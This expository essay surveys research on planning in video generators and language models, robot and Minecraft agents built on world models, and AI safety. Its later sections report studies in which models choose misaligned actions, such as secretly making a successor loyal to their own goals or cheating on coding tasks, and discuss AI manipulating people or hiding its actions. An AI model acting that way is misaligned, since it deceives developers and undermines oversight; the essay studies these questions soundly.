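Suppose a long sofa stands between the woman in the keys scene and the drawer she wants to search. The route around its left end looks shorter, but a bookcase blocks it further along, so she should go right from the start.

Planning means choosing an action by working out in advance what it and later actions would lead to. A model that plans would show the woman turning right because of the bookcase, but a model that doesn't plan could produce the same video by chance or because people in its training footage usually walk on that side.

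*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction for rhyming poems. A model that improvises writes the second line word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the end. A model that plans picks the rhyme first and writes a line that leads up to it. Three questions help to tell planning from improvisation:

- Does the model settle on a later step before it produces the earlier ones?
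- If researchers change the internal state that holds the later step, do the earlier steps change to fit?
- Does the model still succeed when the problem takes more steps?

Length is the easiest of these to test, but a model can fail a long problem for reasons unrelated to planning, such as the video ending before the solution is complete.

A diffusion video generator updates the whole clip at every denoising step, and no frame is finished before the others (*Memento*, 2026). So "before" has a less obvious meaning here than in a language model, which produces its words in order. Researchers can still ask whether the route appears at an earlier denoising step than the details. But the rough layout of a generated picture generally settles before its details do, so a route could settle early without the model having worked out where it leads.

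A more direct test would use two scenes that are identical near the woman, but with the bookcase blocking the left side in one and the right side in the other. If her first step is toward the open side in both, the model must have used information about a later part of the route.

### Reading the route from an unfinished video

In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) tracked how routes form during denoising. They mainly used the game Frozen Lake, in which an elf has to cross a grid to a gift without stepping on any lake cells. They gave two video generators, Wan2.2-14B and HunyuanVideo-1.5, a picture of the grid and a prompt asking for an animation of the elf walking to the gift. They tested more than 480 layouts in total, including a second collection of mazes.

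Both generators use flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion training described earlier. Training mixes a clean clip $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon,$$

and the network learns to predict the difference $v = \epsilon - x_0$. Subtracting $t\,v$ from $x_t$ leaves exactly $x_0$, so the network's output at any step can be turned into a guess at the finished clip:

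$$\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta(x_t, t).$$

The early guesses are blurry, but they show where something is moving. Newman and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the amount of motion in each grid cell of these guesses with that in the finished video. On 163 four-by-four grids, the similarity for Wan2.2 averaged 93% after five of the forty denoising steps and was almost perfect after ten. Videos that started from different noise were only about 32% similar, so the high similarity isn't just because all routes across a small grid look alike.

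The researchers also added noise back to unfinished videos and let the model complete them again. The new route differed from the old one by at most 25%. They conclude that the starting noise largely determines the route.

This finding saves a lot of computing. Forty denoising steps produce one finished video, so 400 steps produce ten. With the same 400 steps, one can start 73 videos, stop each after five steps, and finish only the most promising. A small program chooses which to finish by scoring the rough route:

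$$c = 1 - \frac{d(\text{end}, \text{gift})}{d(\text{start}, \text{gift})} - 0.5\,\lambda,$$

where $d$ is the distance in cells and $\lambda$ is the share of frames in which the elf is on a lake. For long routes, the researchers also chained videos together by using the last frame of a promising one as the first frame of the next. The table shows the percentage of grids that Wan2.2 solved with at least one of two selected videos.

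| Method | Denoising steps | 4×4 | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish every video | 400 | 86.8 | 43.6 | 22.1 | 9.9 |
| Select by early route | 400 | 98.7 | 55.1 | 33.8 | 19.7 |
| Select and chain | 1,200 | 98.7 | 88.5 | 46.8 | 22.5 |

The chained videos were allowed three times as much computation, so the last two rows aren't directly comparable. Much of the success also depended on the selecting program, which had access to the positions of the lakes and the gift. On the largest grids, the videos it chose succeeded 9.9% of the time, compared with 1.8% for videos picked at random. The generator committed to bad routes as readily as to good ones, so early commitment shows when the route settles, but not that the model has checked whether the route works.

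### Where longer mazes defeat the models

Route length mattered far more than the number of lakes. On eight-by-eight grids, success had a correlation of −0.81 with route length and close to zero with lake density. Wan2.2 reliably solved routes of up to nine moves, even on large grids, but solved fewer than 10% of those of 13 or more. On routes of 10 to 13 moves, finishing every video solved 7% of the mazes, selecting by early route solved 16%, and chaining solved 67%. Beyond 13 moves, chaining solved only 15%.

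Newman and colleagues suspect that the video is too short for the elf to finish a long walk. Wan2.2's clips had 81 frames at 16 frames a second, or about five seconds. If that is the whole explanation, the limit comes from the elf's walking speed and has little to do with planning. But clip length can't be the only limit, because HunyuanVideo's clips were also about five seconds long and it almost never solved routes of more than nine moves. The version they used takes only eight denoising steps and often broke the rules even on small grids.

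Chaining can't extend a route forever either, because errors build up from one video to the next. In *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), the consistency of videos from Wan 2.1, an earlier version of the generator, fell from about 90% to 30% over nine rounds.

A few specially designed grids are more informative about planning than the main results:

| Type of grid | Moves needed | Single videos that succeeded | Most common failure |
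|---|---|---|---|
| Gift very close, clear path | 1–2 | 60% | Gift moves, or elf takes a wrong path |
| Narrow corridor between lakes | 3–7 | 69% | Elf enters a lake |
| Gift almost next to the elf, lake in the way | 4–5 | 6% | Elf enters a lake |
| Gift two cells away, long way round | 8 | 29% | Gift moves |
| Gift two cells away, longer way round | 12 | 0% | Gift moves |

When the gift was almost next to the elf but behind a lake, Wan2.2 nearly always failed, although the route took only four or five moves. It did much better in narrow corridors of similar length. This pattern fits a model that moves the elf towards the gift and follows whatever path is visible, without working out where each move leads. On many ordinary grids, that approach would be enough. The 29% success rate on eight-move detours suggests that the model can sometimes do more, but that figure comes from only two grids,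 and the result for nearby gifts comes from only four.

Sometimes the gift slid towards the elf, or a second elf appeared beside it. Newman and colleagues call this cheating and see it as a bias towards reaching the goal over obeying the rules. A simpler description is that the prompt asked for a video ending with the elf touching the gift, and the model produced one. The goal came from the prompt, so this doesn't show that video training gave the model a goal.

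### Several routes at once

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, describe a model that settles on an answer less quickly. They decoded unfinished videos in the same way and often saw several possible answers at once. For example, a robot in a maze took both the upper and the lower path before one path faded. Of 200 examples they inspected, 72% showed overlapping or competing answers. They conclude that the model explores several solutions and discards the bad ones.

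The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look. Wang and colleagues used more varied problems and mostly tested a version of Wan2.2 with extra training on reasoning videos, in which competing answers were much more visible than in ordinary generators. Newman and colleagues themselves found that, on larger grids, it was better to wait 10 or 15 steps before judging a route.

But a model can show two routes at once without having compared them. As with pixel prediction, the squared-error loss leads the network to blend clips it can't tell apart. One route would then fade as the noise cleared, whether or not the model had evaluated either. Wang and colleagues reply that the candidates are sensible answers to the problem and not just blur. This is good evidence that the model narrows its options to reasonable ones, but not that it works out which one succeeds.

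The researchers also added noise to find out where the reasoning happens. Replacing every frame with noise at a single denoising step cut the benchmark score from 0.685 to below 0.3, while replacing a single frame with noise at every step lowered it much less. The result fits their view that the model works on all frames together instead of reasoning from one frame to the next. However, the comparison is uneven, because the first intervention erases everything the model has generated up to that step, while the second leaves neighbouring frames that the model can use to repair the damage.

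A more precise intervention swapped activations between two scenes. Changing one middle layer at the first denoising step could reverse which object the model picked out, which is causal evidence about the choice of a target. The equivalent experiment for planning would copy the later part of a route from one unfinished video into another and check whether the first turn changed.

### Veo 3 and its successors

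The mazes became popular partly through *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested Google's Veo 3 on dozens of visual tasks "zero-shot", meaning with a picture and a written instruction but no extra training. Veo 3 solved 78% of five-by-five mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2. A model that succeeded on only one attempt in seven could reach 78% this way, so Veo 3 can solve such mazes, but not necessarily reliably.

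Wiedemer and colleagues propose that a video's frames can serve the same purpose as a language model's written reasoning steps, an idea they call "chain-of-frames". The denoising results are evidence against taking this idea literally, at least for the open models that other researchers have examined. A diffusion model revises its first and last frames together, whereas a language model can use the sentence it has just generated to produce the next one.

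Text conditioning is a problem here too. A language model rewrites each prompt before Veo 3 receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think some solutions, such as those to Sudokus, probably came from the rewriter. For mazes, they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably find the route from the picture alone. Veo 3's video component therefore probably contributed something essential, though it had also learned from captions.

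Veo 3 did worse than chance on visual analogies that involved reflecting or rotating an object, and it failed to plan how to move a sofa through a small door. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the model promising on short spatial problems but limited on long chains of cause and effect and on abstract logic.

Its successors still do much worse than people. On the benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, people scored 0.97, OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 0.55 and Veo 3.1 scored 0.48. The ordinary version of Wan2.2 scored 0.37, and extra training on reasoning videos raised this to 0.69. Even on kinds of task left out of the extra training, the score rose from 0.33 to 0.61. So video generators are weak partly because they haven't had the practice at solving problems that language models usually get in their later training.

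### The same puzzles as pictures and as text

*Rethinking Visual Intelligence* made the most direct comparison of a video model and a language model on problems of this kind. It trained adapters, small sets of extra weights that learn a new task while the original weights stay fixed, for a video generator, CogVideoX1.5-5B, and a language model of similar size, Qwen3-4B. The language model received each puzzle as a grid in JSON, a plain-text data format, and had to write the solution in the same format. The video model learned from short clips that switched from a picture of the puzzle to a picture of the solution, always with the same uninformative text prompt.

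The table shows accuracy in per cent after 100 and after 1,000 training examples.

| Task | Video, 100 | Language, 100 | Video, 1,000 | Language, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 60 | 1 | 79 | 14 |
| Small Sudoku | 91 | 78 | 91 | 90 |
| Hitori (a number puzzle) | 92 | 28 | 96 | 86 |
| Connect 4, winning move | 85 | 69 | 90 | 76 |
| Chess, checkmate in one | 8 | 24 | 22 | 56 |
| Maze, 21×21 | 94 | 0.5 | 100 (with 300 examples) | 50 |
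| Maze, trained on 13×13, tested on 21×21 | 59 | 0 | 87 | 34 |
| Shortest path | 70 | 5 | 95 | 50 |

The video model outperformed the language model on every task except chess, an exception the paper attributes to the amount of chess in written text. With 5,000 examples, the language model reached 93% on the ordinary mazes, so learning speed accounted for much of the difference there. On mazes larger than those in training, the language model still did much worse, scoring 53% to the video model's 94%.

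The video model also did better on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles in which a model must work out a rule from two to five examples and apply it to a new grid. It solved 16.8% of the tasks in two attempts, compared with 8% for the language model. On a related test, ConceptARC, the video model scored 33% and the language model 24%. But four video models ranged from 19% to 41% on that test, so scores varied more among video models than between these two models.

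Each model gets the maze in its natural format so that a video model doesn't fail just because it can't read JSON. But the comparison may still be unfair, because the two formats turn the same maze into different problems. A cell and the one below it touch in a picture but are a whole row apart in a grid written row by row, so the language model has to count positions to work out that they're adjacent.

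The form of the answer matters even more for planning. The adapted language model had to write the solution from the top row down without reasoning first, so it had to commit to the start of the route before writing anything about the rest, whereas the video model could revise the whole picture at every denoising step. A fairer test would let the language model reason in words before answering.

The paper overstates how well its setup isolates the effect of video pretraining, because the two networks also differ in architecture, in how they produce an answer and in how they receive neighbouring cells. Training the same video network from random weights, or after pretraining on still images alone, would show how much video contributed. In the paper's Sudoku tests, adding pictures did not help Gemma, a vision-language model. It solved 6% of the puzzles from text, with or without pictures, and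 none from pictures alone. Like the playback-speed results for V-JEPA, this shows that some models that combine vision and language make little use of their visual part, but it does not show what video training adds.

These results still count against any general claim that video training leaves a model worse at problems that seem to need planning, but they don't show that the video model planned. The clips showed only the finished route through a maze, not anyone walking it. One can find that route by repeatedly filling in dead ends until a single path remains, without thinking about what comes first or next. The paper didn't look inside the models to see which method they used.

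### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, now outdated Anthropic model. In Anthropic's example, the first line of a couplet ends "had to grab it", and the model continues "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

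The researchers found internal features for the rhyme and for the word "rabbit" that were active before the model wrote the line. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the line ended in "habit" when they suppressed the "rabbit" feature and in "jaguar" when they suppressed the feature for the rhyme. So the information the model had in advance about its last word affected which word it wrote.

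It is harder to show that the chosen rhyme also shapes the words leading up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) calls this influence backward planning, and representing the rhyme in advance forward planning. It argues that planning requires both, and reports evidence of planning in 23 open models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found weaker evidence of backward planning in the Qwen-3 models it tested. Steering the larger models towards a new rhyme often changed the last word, but the words before it didn't make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers kept those words and removed the steering, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

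In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) distinguished what a model represents from what it uses. They tested models from three open families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe could predict the second line's rhyme from activations at the line break before it. In ordinary text, probes looking eight words or word-pieces ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

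They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. In every other model, it had almost no effect. Those models seem to take the rhyme from the end of the first line when they generate the rhyming word, so they don't use the information at the line break. The 63% comes from only five pairs of poems, with a confidence interval from 48% to 78%, but the contrast with the other models is clear.

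Several models would therefore have seemed to plan if tested with a probe alone, although only one relied on the information the probe found. Video researchers face the same risk when they read a route from an unfinished clip.

### A language model on a grid

Grid navigation tests language models on a task closer to the maze experiments. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, was the model that sometimes picked up a useless key in the study by Arghal and colleagues. It received the grid as text, reasoned in words and chose one move at a time. It chose a best possible move 97% of the time on seven-by-seven grids and 79% on fifteen-by-fifteen grids.

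These figures look much better than those for video generators, but they are for single moves, and a video is correct only if the whole route is. If mistakes were independent, a model that was right on 97% of its moves would complete a twelve-move route correctly about 70% of the time. At 79%, the figure would be about 6%. GPT-OSS-20B could also recover from a wrong turn, because it saw the updated grid before every move.

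Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to read the model's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder predicted all ten at once, so it couldn't use earlier guesses to work out later ones. Given activations from before the model began to reason, it got the first move right 42% of the time and all of the first five right 7% of the time. Random guessing would give 25% and 0.1%.

That is some evidence of a plan, but the comparison with random guessing overstates it. Given only that the goal was below and to the right, a decoder could guess between those two directions at each step and get five in a row right about 3% of the time. The researchers had already found that the activations held a rough map with the goal's approximate position, so the map may explain part of the decoder's success.

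After the model had reasoned, the decoder predicted the first move correctly 66% of the time, but it did worse on sequences of five or more moves than it had before the reasoning. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from the wider route to the next action. The longer plan may also have moved into the written reasoning, where the model can reread it and so doesn't need to keep it in the activations the researchers examined.

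Their attempts to change the model's moves were less successful. Swapping in activations from a grid where the agent or goal was in a different place had an effect only when they swapped every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it answered. They haven't yet shown that the plan they decoded guides the model's moves.

### Routes and errands

There is therefore some causal evidence that two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B, choose a later word in advance, and clear evidence that video generators settle on a route early. These results are a poor basis for ranking the two kinds of model because the tasks differ. A rhyme is one word at the end of a short line, most of which could lead to several rhymes, while every move in a maze has to fit the one before it.

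The same model can do well or badly at the same maze depending on its format. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Veo 3 on small mazes drawn with text characters, but Wiedemer and colleagues found that Gemini struggled when the mazes were pictures. On nine-by-nine mazes, Veo 3 did better even when Gemini had the text version. These results and the language model's advantage at chess imply that at least part of the difference between video and language models comes from how familiar they are with the material, rather than from a general ability to plan.

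The video studies also provide very little evidence about long tasks that people would normally describe in words. Suppose the woman's drawer is locked, a neighbour has the spare key, and the neighbour leaves for work at eight. The woman has to visit the neighbour first, but a picture of the room would not show that. In a simple version of such a problem, GPT-OSS-20B had to fetch a key to open a door and reached the goal in every run, but the task was set on a grid and the instructions explained what the key was for.

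Researchers could test whether video models struggle because of the kind of problem or because they plan poorly by giving them mazes and errands with the same structure. A maze is a set of places connected by possible moves. An errand has the same structure if each place stands for a state of affairs, such as "the neighbour has the key", and each move for an action that changes it. Researchers could turn one network of states into a floor plan and an errand, present each as pictures and as text, and vary the number of steps. If video models matched text models on floor plans but did worse on errands of the same length, the kind of problem would explain the difference. If they fell behind on both as the number of steps grew, even with enough video time to show every step, the weakness would be in planning itself.

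## Agents built on video world models, and where their goals come from

A video generator may settle on a route early, but it never has to follow that route itself. To build an agent, engineers have to add a goal and a way to choose actions. The contribution of each part is easy to see in V-JEPA 2-AC, the version of V-JEPA 2 that controls a robot arm.

Assran and colleagues trained the V-JEPA 2 encoder on more than a million hours of video, then kept it fixed while they trained a new network of about 300 million parameters, the predictor, on top of it. The predictor learned from less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. Each frame came with seven numbers describing the gripper's position, its angle and how far it was open. An action is the change in these numbers from one frame to the next, a quarter of a second later. Given the encoded current frame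 and an action, the predictor learned to output the encoding of the next frame. The robot data included failed attempts and had no rewards, task descriptions or labels for success.

### How the robot chooses a movement

1. A person supplies a photo of the desired result, such as the gripper holding a cup. The encoder turns this photo and the current camera image into two sets of numbers, $z_g$ and $z_k$.
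2. A search program proposes hundreds of possible action sequences at random.
3. The predictor works out the encoding of what the camera would show after each sequence.
4. The program scores each sequence by how far that prediction is from the goal:

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1,$$

where $a_{1:T}$ is a sequence of $T$ actions, $P$ is the predictor and $s_k$ is the gripper's current state.

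5. The program keeps the sequences with the lowest scores, proposes new ones similar to them, and repeats this several times.
6. The robot carries out only the first action. The camera then takes a new picture, and the process starts again.

Suppose that an encoding had three numbers instead of about 360,000, and that the current image is (2, 5, 1) and the goal is (6, 4, 1). The distance between them is 4 + 1 + 0 = 5. The program tries four actions:

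| Proposed action | Predicted encoding | Distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm left | (1, 5, 1) | 6 |
| 5 cm up | (2, 3, 2) | 6 |
| 5 cm right | (4, 5, 1) | 3 |
| 10 cm right | (5, 4, 2) | 2 |

The two moves to the right are best, so the next proposals are all close to them. After a few rounds, the program settles on 8 cm right, with a predicted distance of 1. After the robot makes that move, the new camera image is (5, 4.5, 1), which is 1.5 from the goal instead of the predicted 1. The program plans the next move from this real image, which stops such errors from building up.

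The photo sets the goal, the search program chooses the action, and the video-trained network only predicts. If someone swaps the photo for one of the gripper on the other side of the table, the same network will help move the gripper there.

### What the robot could do

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learned to map images directly to actions by imitating recorded robot movements. The table shows success rates in per cent, from ten trials in each lab.

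| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Move a cup it is holding | 75 | 15 |
| Move a box it is holding | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65 | 10 |

The box results are odd because a robot has to grasp a box before it can place it. With only twenty trials, chance could have a large effect, and the robot also had more help in the placing task.

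In one of the labs, the team ran the same kind of search with Cosmos, a video generator they had trained further on robot data. The robot reached the target position 80% of the time but never completed a pick-and-place task. Computing each action took four minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC, even though the Cosmos search tried only a tenth as many candidates. Predicting summaries instead of pictures therefore makes this kind of search much more practical.

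The search in that comparison looked only one action ahead, which hardly counts as planning, and no action could move the gripper more than about 13 cm. V-JEPA 2-AC's scores there match its scores for the same lab in the main results, so the main results probably used the same settings.

The robot could still pick things up and place them because people had divided the job into stages, supplying photos of the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The program worked towards the first photo for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that without the intermediate photos, the robot would have to plan further ahead. That is difficult because prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. With ten options at each of the eighteen steps, there would be $10^{18}$ sequences.

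The predictions were also imprecise. In one check, the right move was 10 cm in a particular direction, but the score was lowest for a move of about 5 cm. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

The complete system adapts its behaviour to achieve an end, so it meets the condition for having goals to a small degree. But it has that end only while someone leaves the photo in place, and the end did not come from the video training.

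### An agent that practises inside its world model

V-JEPA 2-AC has to search before every movement. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes an alternative that moves the computation for planning into training. The agent practises on its world model's predictions until it has a good policy, a network that maps observations directly to actions.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used this method to build Dreamer 4, which plays the video game Minecraft. It learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of hired players and never played the real game during training. The training had three phases:

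1. A world model learned to predict the video from earlier frames and the players' mouse and keyboard actions.
2. The researchers defined 20 tasks and took rewards for them from a log of events in the recordings. The model learned to predict these rewards and to imitate what players did when they completed a task.
3. The policy practised inside the world model. Reinforcement learning made an action more likely if it led to more predicted reward than expected, and less likely if it led to less. A penalty kept the policy close to its imitation of the players.

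So the three kinds of data taught Dreamer 4 different things:

| Data | What it taught |
|---|---|
| Video | How the game looks and how it changes |
| Recorded actions | What each key and mouse movement does, and what players tend to do |
| Rewards | Which outcomes to pursue in each task |

To measure how much the world model depended on the actions, Hafner and colleagues trained it on all the video but gave it the actions for only 100 hours. This produced 85% or 100% of the improvement that came from having all the actions, depending on the measure of image accuracy. When the actions came only from the game's ordinary landscapes, the model still achieved 76% to 80% of the improvement in two strange regions that it had seen only in video without actions. So most of what the model learned about the game came from video without actions. However, these experiments tested predictions, and the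 agent that looked for diamonds had actions for all the recordings.

In 1,000 hour-long games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. An agent based on Gemma 3, which had learned from text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Even when both agents only imitated players, the one that started from the video world model did better. This is evidence that learning to predict video helps a model make decisions. But the world model had learned from footage of the same game, so its advantage may come more from the content of that footage than from the video format.

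The diamond was also not a goal that the agent worked towards from the start. In training, a reward loses 0.3% of its value for every step that the agent has to wait. At twenty steps a second, a reward one minute away counts for

$$0.997^{1200} \approx 0.027$$

of its full value. Experienced players need about twenty minutes to find a diamond, and a reward that far away counts for practically nothing. The researchers therefore gave Dreamer 4 a fixed series of tasks that leads to a diamond, much as Assran and colleagues gave their robot a series of photos.

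Hafner and colleagues also tried to keep goals out of the world model. Its predictions can't depend directly on the agent's current task. While the agent was learning its tasks, they trained those predictions only on randomly chosen stretches of play, not on those chosen because a player completed a task. Otherwise the model might have learned to predict success whenever the agent was trying to succeed. A similar problem may have affected Oasis, an earlier Minecraft world model. When a person placed a few blocks, it filled in large structures the person had never built. Hafner and colleagues attribute this to Oasis modeling the game's rules poorly, but it may also have learned what people who place blocks usually go on to build, and predicted the finished building as if the game itself would produce it.

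An agent can get its goals without human recordings. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier version of Dreamer learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, by playing the game and receiving rewards.

Later systems get their rewards in other ways. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, in which the world model predicts success or failure along with the next frames. The system keeps updating the world model with the policy's latest attempts, because a fixed model fails most often in situations that the policy reaches only after it has changed. *Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models* (2026) trains a navigation policy from unlabelled video. Its world model scores possible actions by how similar their predicted results are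 to a goal state. This method doesn't need reward labels, but it still needs a goal state.

Dreamer 4 is a better candidate for having goals than V-JEPA 2-AC, because training made its policy pursue certain outcomes. It learned to do this partly by imitating the players' actions and partly from rewards the researchers chose, not from predicting the video.

### Why a capable agent must contain a world model

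Dreamer 4 had a world model before it had a policy. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, asked whether an agent could become competent at many tasks without learning one. They proved that it could not, given these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of what happens next don't change over time.
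- The agent observes the complete state and does not choose its actions at random.
- For every goal with up to $n$ stages in a broad class, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

Suppose that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $p$. Then someone who knows only what the agent does when given various goals can calculate an estimate $\hat{p}$ that satisfies

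$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In the proof, the agent can succeed in either of two ways and has to choose one. Suppose a sticky drawer opens on 80% of pulls, and the agent will pull it 100 times. Its first action has to show whether it is aiming for the drawer to open at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. If $k$ is 60, a competent agent chooses "more than 60", and if $k$ is 95, it chooses "at most 95". We can estimate how often the drawer opens from the value of $k$ at which the agent switches.

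For this drawer, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$ gives an estimate within about 6 percentage points of the truth. If the agent can handle only 11 stages, the error can be as large as 19 points. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that is good only at goals it must reach with its next action. Richens and colleagues proved that it may be impossible to learn anything about the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

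*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything. These conditions are more realistic, though the extension to random actions requires $\delta$ to be below one half.

The theorem shows that competent pursuit of goals requires a world model, but a system can have an accurate world model and no goals. V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor, for example, has no goal until someone supplies a photo. Richens and colleagues point out that planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, while inverse planning derives a goal from a world model and a policy. Their theorem derives a world model from a policy and its goals. Planning would not need a goal as an input if the world model already determined one.

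A revised version, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), stresses that the theorem proves the policy encodes a world model but does not prove the agent uses that model to plan.

The result suggests that a capable agent must learn something about people if its tasks depend on what they do. A robot that reliably hands the woman her keys before she starts looking for them must have some information about where she will look. But the theorem allows large relative errors about rare events. If people look in the wrong place one time in a hundred, the same agent's estimate of that rate could be off by as much as 1.5 percentage points, so its choices might be consistent with people never being wrong. It could be competent at most household tasks without representing false beliefs.

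### Picking up behaviour from text

Text may affect how a model behaves as well as what it knows about agents, because some text describes how AI systems behave. A language model that developers ask to be an AI assistant might then behave as a reader of those texts would expect.

To test this, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models on about 550 billion tokens each. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles and film plots. The AIs in these documents behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

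The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model had to design its successor and could either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. One set of scenarios came from articles, and the artificial documents covered similar situations. The researchers wrote no such documents for the other set, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, the one its developers would not want.

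| What the model read about AI | Article questions (%) | Textbook questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Very little | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9 | 6 |

A model that guessed would score 50%, so the increase from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that stories about bad AIs make a model bad, especially since it did not carry over to the textbook questions. The drop to 9% is much more convincing, and it did carry over.

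Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely. When they asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, which is hard to explain if models simply copy the behavior described in their training text.

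OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested whether these effects extend to more realistic situations. The researchers took a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained copies on 230,000 of the documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. A third copy did not get this training. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, but gave them no safety training.

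On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two models trained on the extra documents mostly scored about the same, and in some tests both did much better than the third. On average, the three did not differ significantly in tests where they acted as agents, such as attempting impossible coding problems without cheating.

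So training a model on documents about AI can change how it answers questions about AI, but there is little evidence yet that this changes what an agent does. OpenAI notes that the experiment used only one type of document, and perhaps too few. Adding the documents earlier in training might also have a stronger effect, although Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding them only in the last tenth of training.

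A video encoder can't pick up a disposition in this way, because it produces neither words nor actions. But Dreamer 4 took on some of its players' habits by imitating their keyboard and mouse actions. Language models also imitate human behaviour, in their case writing. Training on recorded behaviour can pass on tendencies whether the behaviour is words or movements, while footage without recorded actions mainly teaches a model what tends to happen.

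### Would an AI that knew less about people be safer?

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that AI can be safer if it knows less about people, and recommends more research on AI that doesn't model them. If video teaches a model less about people than text does, one might therefore infer that video-trained AI would be safer.

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a transport system for a new city. If the AI has learned nothing about people and its design looks good to human experts, the design is probably good. But if the AI has learned what people approve of, it may have found a bad design that looks good. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so that the exam no longer measures what the student knows. They also argue that an AI with a good model of human psychology could more easily manipulate people or hide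 what it was doing, so a programming mistake in such an AI could do more harm.

However, Kumar and Garrabrant group human-generated video with text as data that would teach an AI about people, rather than treating video as the safe alternative. They contrast both with virtual worlds generated by a computer program. The earlier Dreamer fits their proposal fairly well because it learned without human recordings. V-JEPA 2 doesn't fit, since it learned from a huge collection of footage of people and needed only a little fine-tuning to match human judgements of social scenes much better.

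Yann LeCun, one of the researchers behind V-JEPA 2, makes a different argument for the safety of systems with world models, one that doesn't require the AI to be ignorant of people. In a lecture transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he calls for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" and contrasts them with language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. In the design described in LeCun's (2026) slides, the system searches for actions that accomplish a task while obeying safety guardrails.

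In a system like V-JEPA 2-AC, a guardrail could be an extra term in the score,

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{safe}} = \lVert \hat{z} - z_g \rVert_1 + \mu H(\hat{z}),$$

where $\hat{z}$ is the predicted outcome, $H$ estimates how harmful it is, and $\mu$ sets how much harm counts. An engineer can inspect the goal and the penalty directly, which is a real advantage over having to work out a language model's tendencies from its behaviour. But the penalty prevents only harm that the world model predicts and $H$ recognises.

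There are two main objections to the idea that video-trained systems are safe because they know little about agents. The first is that a world model becomes part of an agent as soon as someone adds a planner and a goal. LeCun's slides describe building agents this way at his company, AMI Labs. Richens and colleagues similarly argue that an accurate world model can be used to find a good policy for any well-defined objective. The V-JEPA 2-AC robot has no goals of its own, but a person could still give it harmful ones. For example, it would try to knock a cup off the table if someone gave it a photo of the cup on the floor as its goal.

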